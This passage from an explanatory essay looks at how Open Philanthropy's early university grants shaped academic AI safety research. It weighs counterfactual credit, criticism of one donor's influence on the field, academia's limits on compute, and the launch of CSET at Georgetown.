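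Academics also remain more doubtful about the most dramatic predictions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical than those at leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The sample is small, but the result fits the surveys. Computer scientists have accepted safety as a subject, but not every belief that led Open Philanthropy to fund it.

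### The other causes

Many academics were already interested in AI safety before Open Philanthropy made its first big university grant. About 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute for funding in early 2015, with only a few weeks' notice. Many of them may have been looking for any money they could get, but the response suggests that the shortage of AI safety research was at least partly due to a lack of funding. Russell's views on advanced AI were also well known by then, and AI Impacts included an excerpt from his argument in its 2016 survey.

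The companies' own researchers did much to make the subject respectable. Campos and Schiff say in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that empirical research of the kind OpenAI favoured was one of the main things that brought AI safety into mainstream academia. Their example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed problems that machine learning researchers could study with ordinary experiments. It came out in June 2016, two months before the Berkeley grant, and most of its authors worked at companies. Open Philanthropy had close ties to several of them, but the paper did not depend on a university grant.

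In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published research on learning from human feedback, the method developers later used to train chatbots. Dewey called the work very promising and said that Open Philanthropy was not funding the collaboration or directly involved in it, though it had a separate partnership with OpenAI. Nothing from the early university grants has been used nearly as widely.

ChatGPT drew the public's interest to AI safety, and then students'. In 2023 hundreds of professors signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to Campos and Schiff. Bengio changed his view of the danger around the same time, six years after his institute received its grant. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post based on its author's own table of events, estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

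The post also found that money and research attention rarely moved together. Work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That is a reason to doubt that a topic needs grants to grow. But a count of grants leaves out salaries at companies, which have employed many of the best-known interpretability researchers, so the topic may have had plenty of funding that the count missed.

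ChatGPT came too late to explain the change in researchers' stated priorities. The grants came early enough, but they reached only a few laboratories directly, and the surveys covered thousands of researchers whom Open Philanthropy never paid. Papers from companies, public warnings and the visible failures of image classifiers reached far more people than the grants did.

### If the grants had never been made

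Campos and Schiff illustrate how funders in this field think about credit with the example of a grant to Alice. The grant's impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If ten other teams were working on her problem, they might soon have found her results anyway. The Stanford work on certified defences resembles this case, because Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had a similar method at about the same time.

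The best argument that the early grants mattered is that they paid for training when few students wanted it, and some of the people they helped were ready to teach when many did. A field's researchers are harder to replace at short notice than its results. Students who began a doctorate in 2023 because of ChatGPT needed supervisors when they started. Those students will mostly finish around 2028, so money given in 2023 could not have trained supervisors in time.

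There are few such people, however. Aditi Raghunathan is a good example, since Open Philanthropy funded her both as a student and as a professor. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Krueger had all taken up the subject before the relevant grants, so the money did not recruit them, though it may have made it easier for them to stay in universities, which is valuable.

Other funders would probably not have replaced Open Philanthropy quickly. Dewey said in 2017 that few had entered the field in the previous year, even though public attention was growing. The Future of Life Institute had already awarded most of the first round of grants funded by Musk, and the National Science Foundation did not fund a workshop at CHAI until 2022. Without Open Philanthropy's grants, the field would probably have had fewer trained academics when ChatGPT appeared, and companies would have employed a larger share of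 the people who knew the subject. Computer science departments would still have become interested by the mid-2020s, because the AI systems of that time would have drawn their attention.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an overall assessment of its early university grants. It renewed its grants to Russell and Liang, which suggests it was satisfied with those two. Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical safety grants, later acknowledged in an EA Forum comment that a shortage of staff had held back technical grantmaking for a year or two. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects in the field were ready for funding.

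One would expect more of them if the early programme had produced many independent researchers. Perhaps it trained good people who then joined companies and no longer needed grants, as many CHAI graduates did. An understaffed team may also have missed existing projects. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, still reported a shortage of people with the necessary technical skills.

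### The influence of one donor

Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI by 2023, and say the money let it express "its strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. The university grants before 2020 came to roughly $18 million, or about 5% of that total. They were a small part of the donor's influence, but they went to institutions that outsiders trust more than they trust a donor.

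Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, the distant future and existential risk have formed a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. In their account, forums and career advice bring in new members. Forecasts, research papers and prize competitions then support the beliefs that attracted them, and members carry those beliefs into companies, universities and government. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru was harsher in 2022, writing that effective altruism's money was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety that helped build the powerful systems its supporters said they feared and neglected people whom AI was already harming.

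A donor can have this effect without asking anyone for a particular result. Suppose 200 students apply for eight fellowships, and the selectors favour applicants who care about the long-term effects of AI. Every winner may be honest and free to choose a topic. Rejected students who wanted to study how benefit offices use faulty software may be just as able, but they have to find money elsewhere. After several rounds, the donor's priorities look like those of the best young researchers. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described a similar pull towards one branch of interpretability, in a line quoted in Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

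Social ties make the problem worse, because funders and researchers often know each other well and have few reasons to offend each other. Transformer gives several examples of people who moved between the companies, the nonprofits and the funder. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which therefore pays for some of the criticism of its own influence.

Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence on research applies less to the early university grants than to the rest of the programme. Open Philanthropy let Liang and Bengio change direction, and Liang later led a project that measured bias and toxicity along with accuracy. At least three of the first 15 fellows were working on fairness, bias or the social effects of algorithms. A tenured professor can also refuse a donor more easily than a nonprofit director who has to meet payroll. CHAI is a partial exception because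 it depends on gifts, though its professors do not need them to keep their jobs.

The concern behind AI safety predates Open Philanthropy. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which is critical of the field and draws on Ahmed and colleagues, traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. This history counters the charge that a donor created the subject, but not the complaint about selection, since an old idea can still receive more than its share of money.

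More funders would help with that. Several governments now pay for safety research, and foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund AI safety and governance work. Even so, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into its programme on transformative AI since January 2024. *Expert Survey* warns that funders without good guidance may follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, which could happen even with many donors.

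### Slow universities and faster AI

Some people who share the funder's worries think it should have spent less on universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". The average doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time for someone who expects human-level AI within two years.

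These problems were less serious when Open Philanthropy made the grants. In 2017 an academic could still train a respectable language model on a few chips, and much of the funded research needed only a small simulation or a robot arm. The objection is stronger against the renewals, which came after the cost of leading models had risen sharply. Some safety questions are still cheap to study, such as the theory of the off-switch game, which needs no chips. But a company may ignore a result that nobody has tested on a large model.

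Companies have disadvantages too. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look. Another former researcher there said that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Professors have less computing power but can publish embarrassing results. The criticism that the field is insular also favours universities, since many safety researchers outside them publish mainly on their own forums, where people from other fields are less likely to check the work.

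The charge that the grants helped to speed up AI is more troubling. In 2017 Dewey said the worst case was that Open Philanthropy would build the field and alignment would turn out to be easier than expected, which he thought "seems pretty good". He left out a worse case, in which a safety programme trains people who make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to control it. The clearest examples among the fellows are Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models, and Aidan Gomez, who started a language-model company. Developers also used the tests from Steinhardt's group to advertise their progress.

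The grants probably deserve little blame for this, because Brown and Gomez were already making AI more capable when they won the fellowship and would very likely have finished their doctorates without it. The same reasoning limits the credit the grants deserve elsewhere, since the fellowship may also have made no difference to several of the fellows who went on to work on safety.

### Policy research at Georgetown

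Alignment was an easier field for Open Philanthropy to build than AI policy. Dewey said of policy in 2017 that the staff were "not really sure how to build this field" and did not know where to find people who understood machine learning as well as international politics and the history of technology. Less than two years later, in 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, far more than it had given any alignment laboratory.

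That was $11 million a year, ten times the annual average of the first Berkeley grant. It was also about three times as much as all the university alignment grants before 2020 combined. When Open Philanthropy supported a computer science professor, the university had already built the department, paid most of the salary and attracted the students, so a few hundred thousand dollars a year could change what a laboratory studied. No university had an equivalent department for AI strategy, so the funder had to pay for most of a new institution, including full-time analysts who might otherwise have worked in government. The larger sum therefore does not mean that the funder's staff had become more confident about policy.

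Like the alignment grants, the CSET grant began with an established insider. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had led the research agency of the US intelligence services, so officials had as much reason to listen to him as computer scientists had to listen to Russell. But CHAI needed other academics to take up its questions and train students in them, whereas CSET could succeed by briefing officials. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that money for governance ran ahead of publications on it, as one would expect if much of that money paid for advice to governments rather than academic papers.
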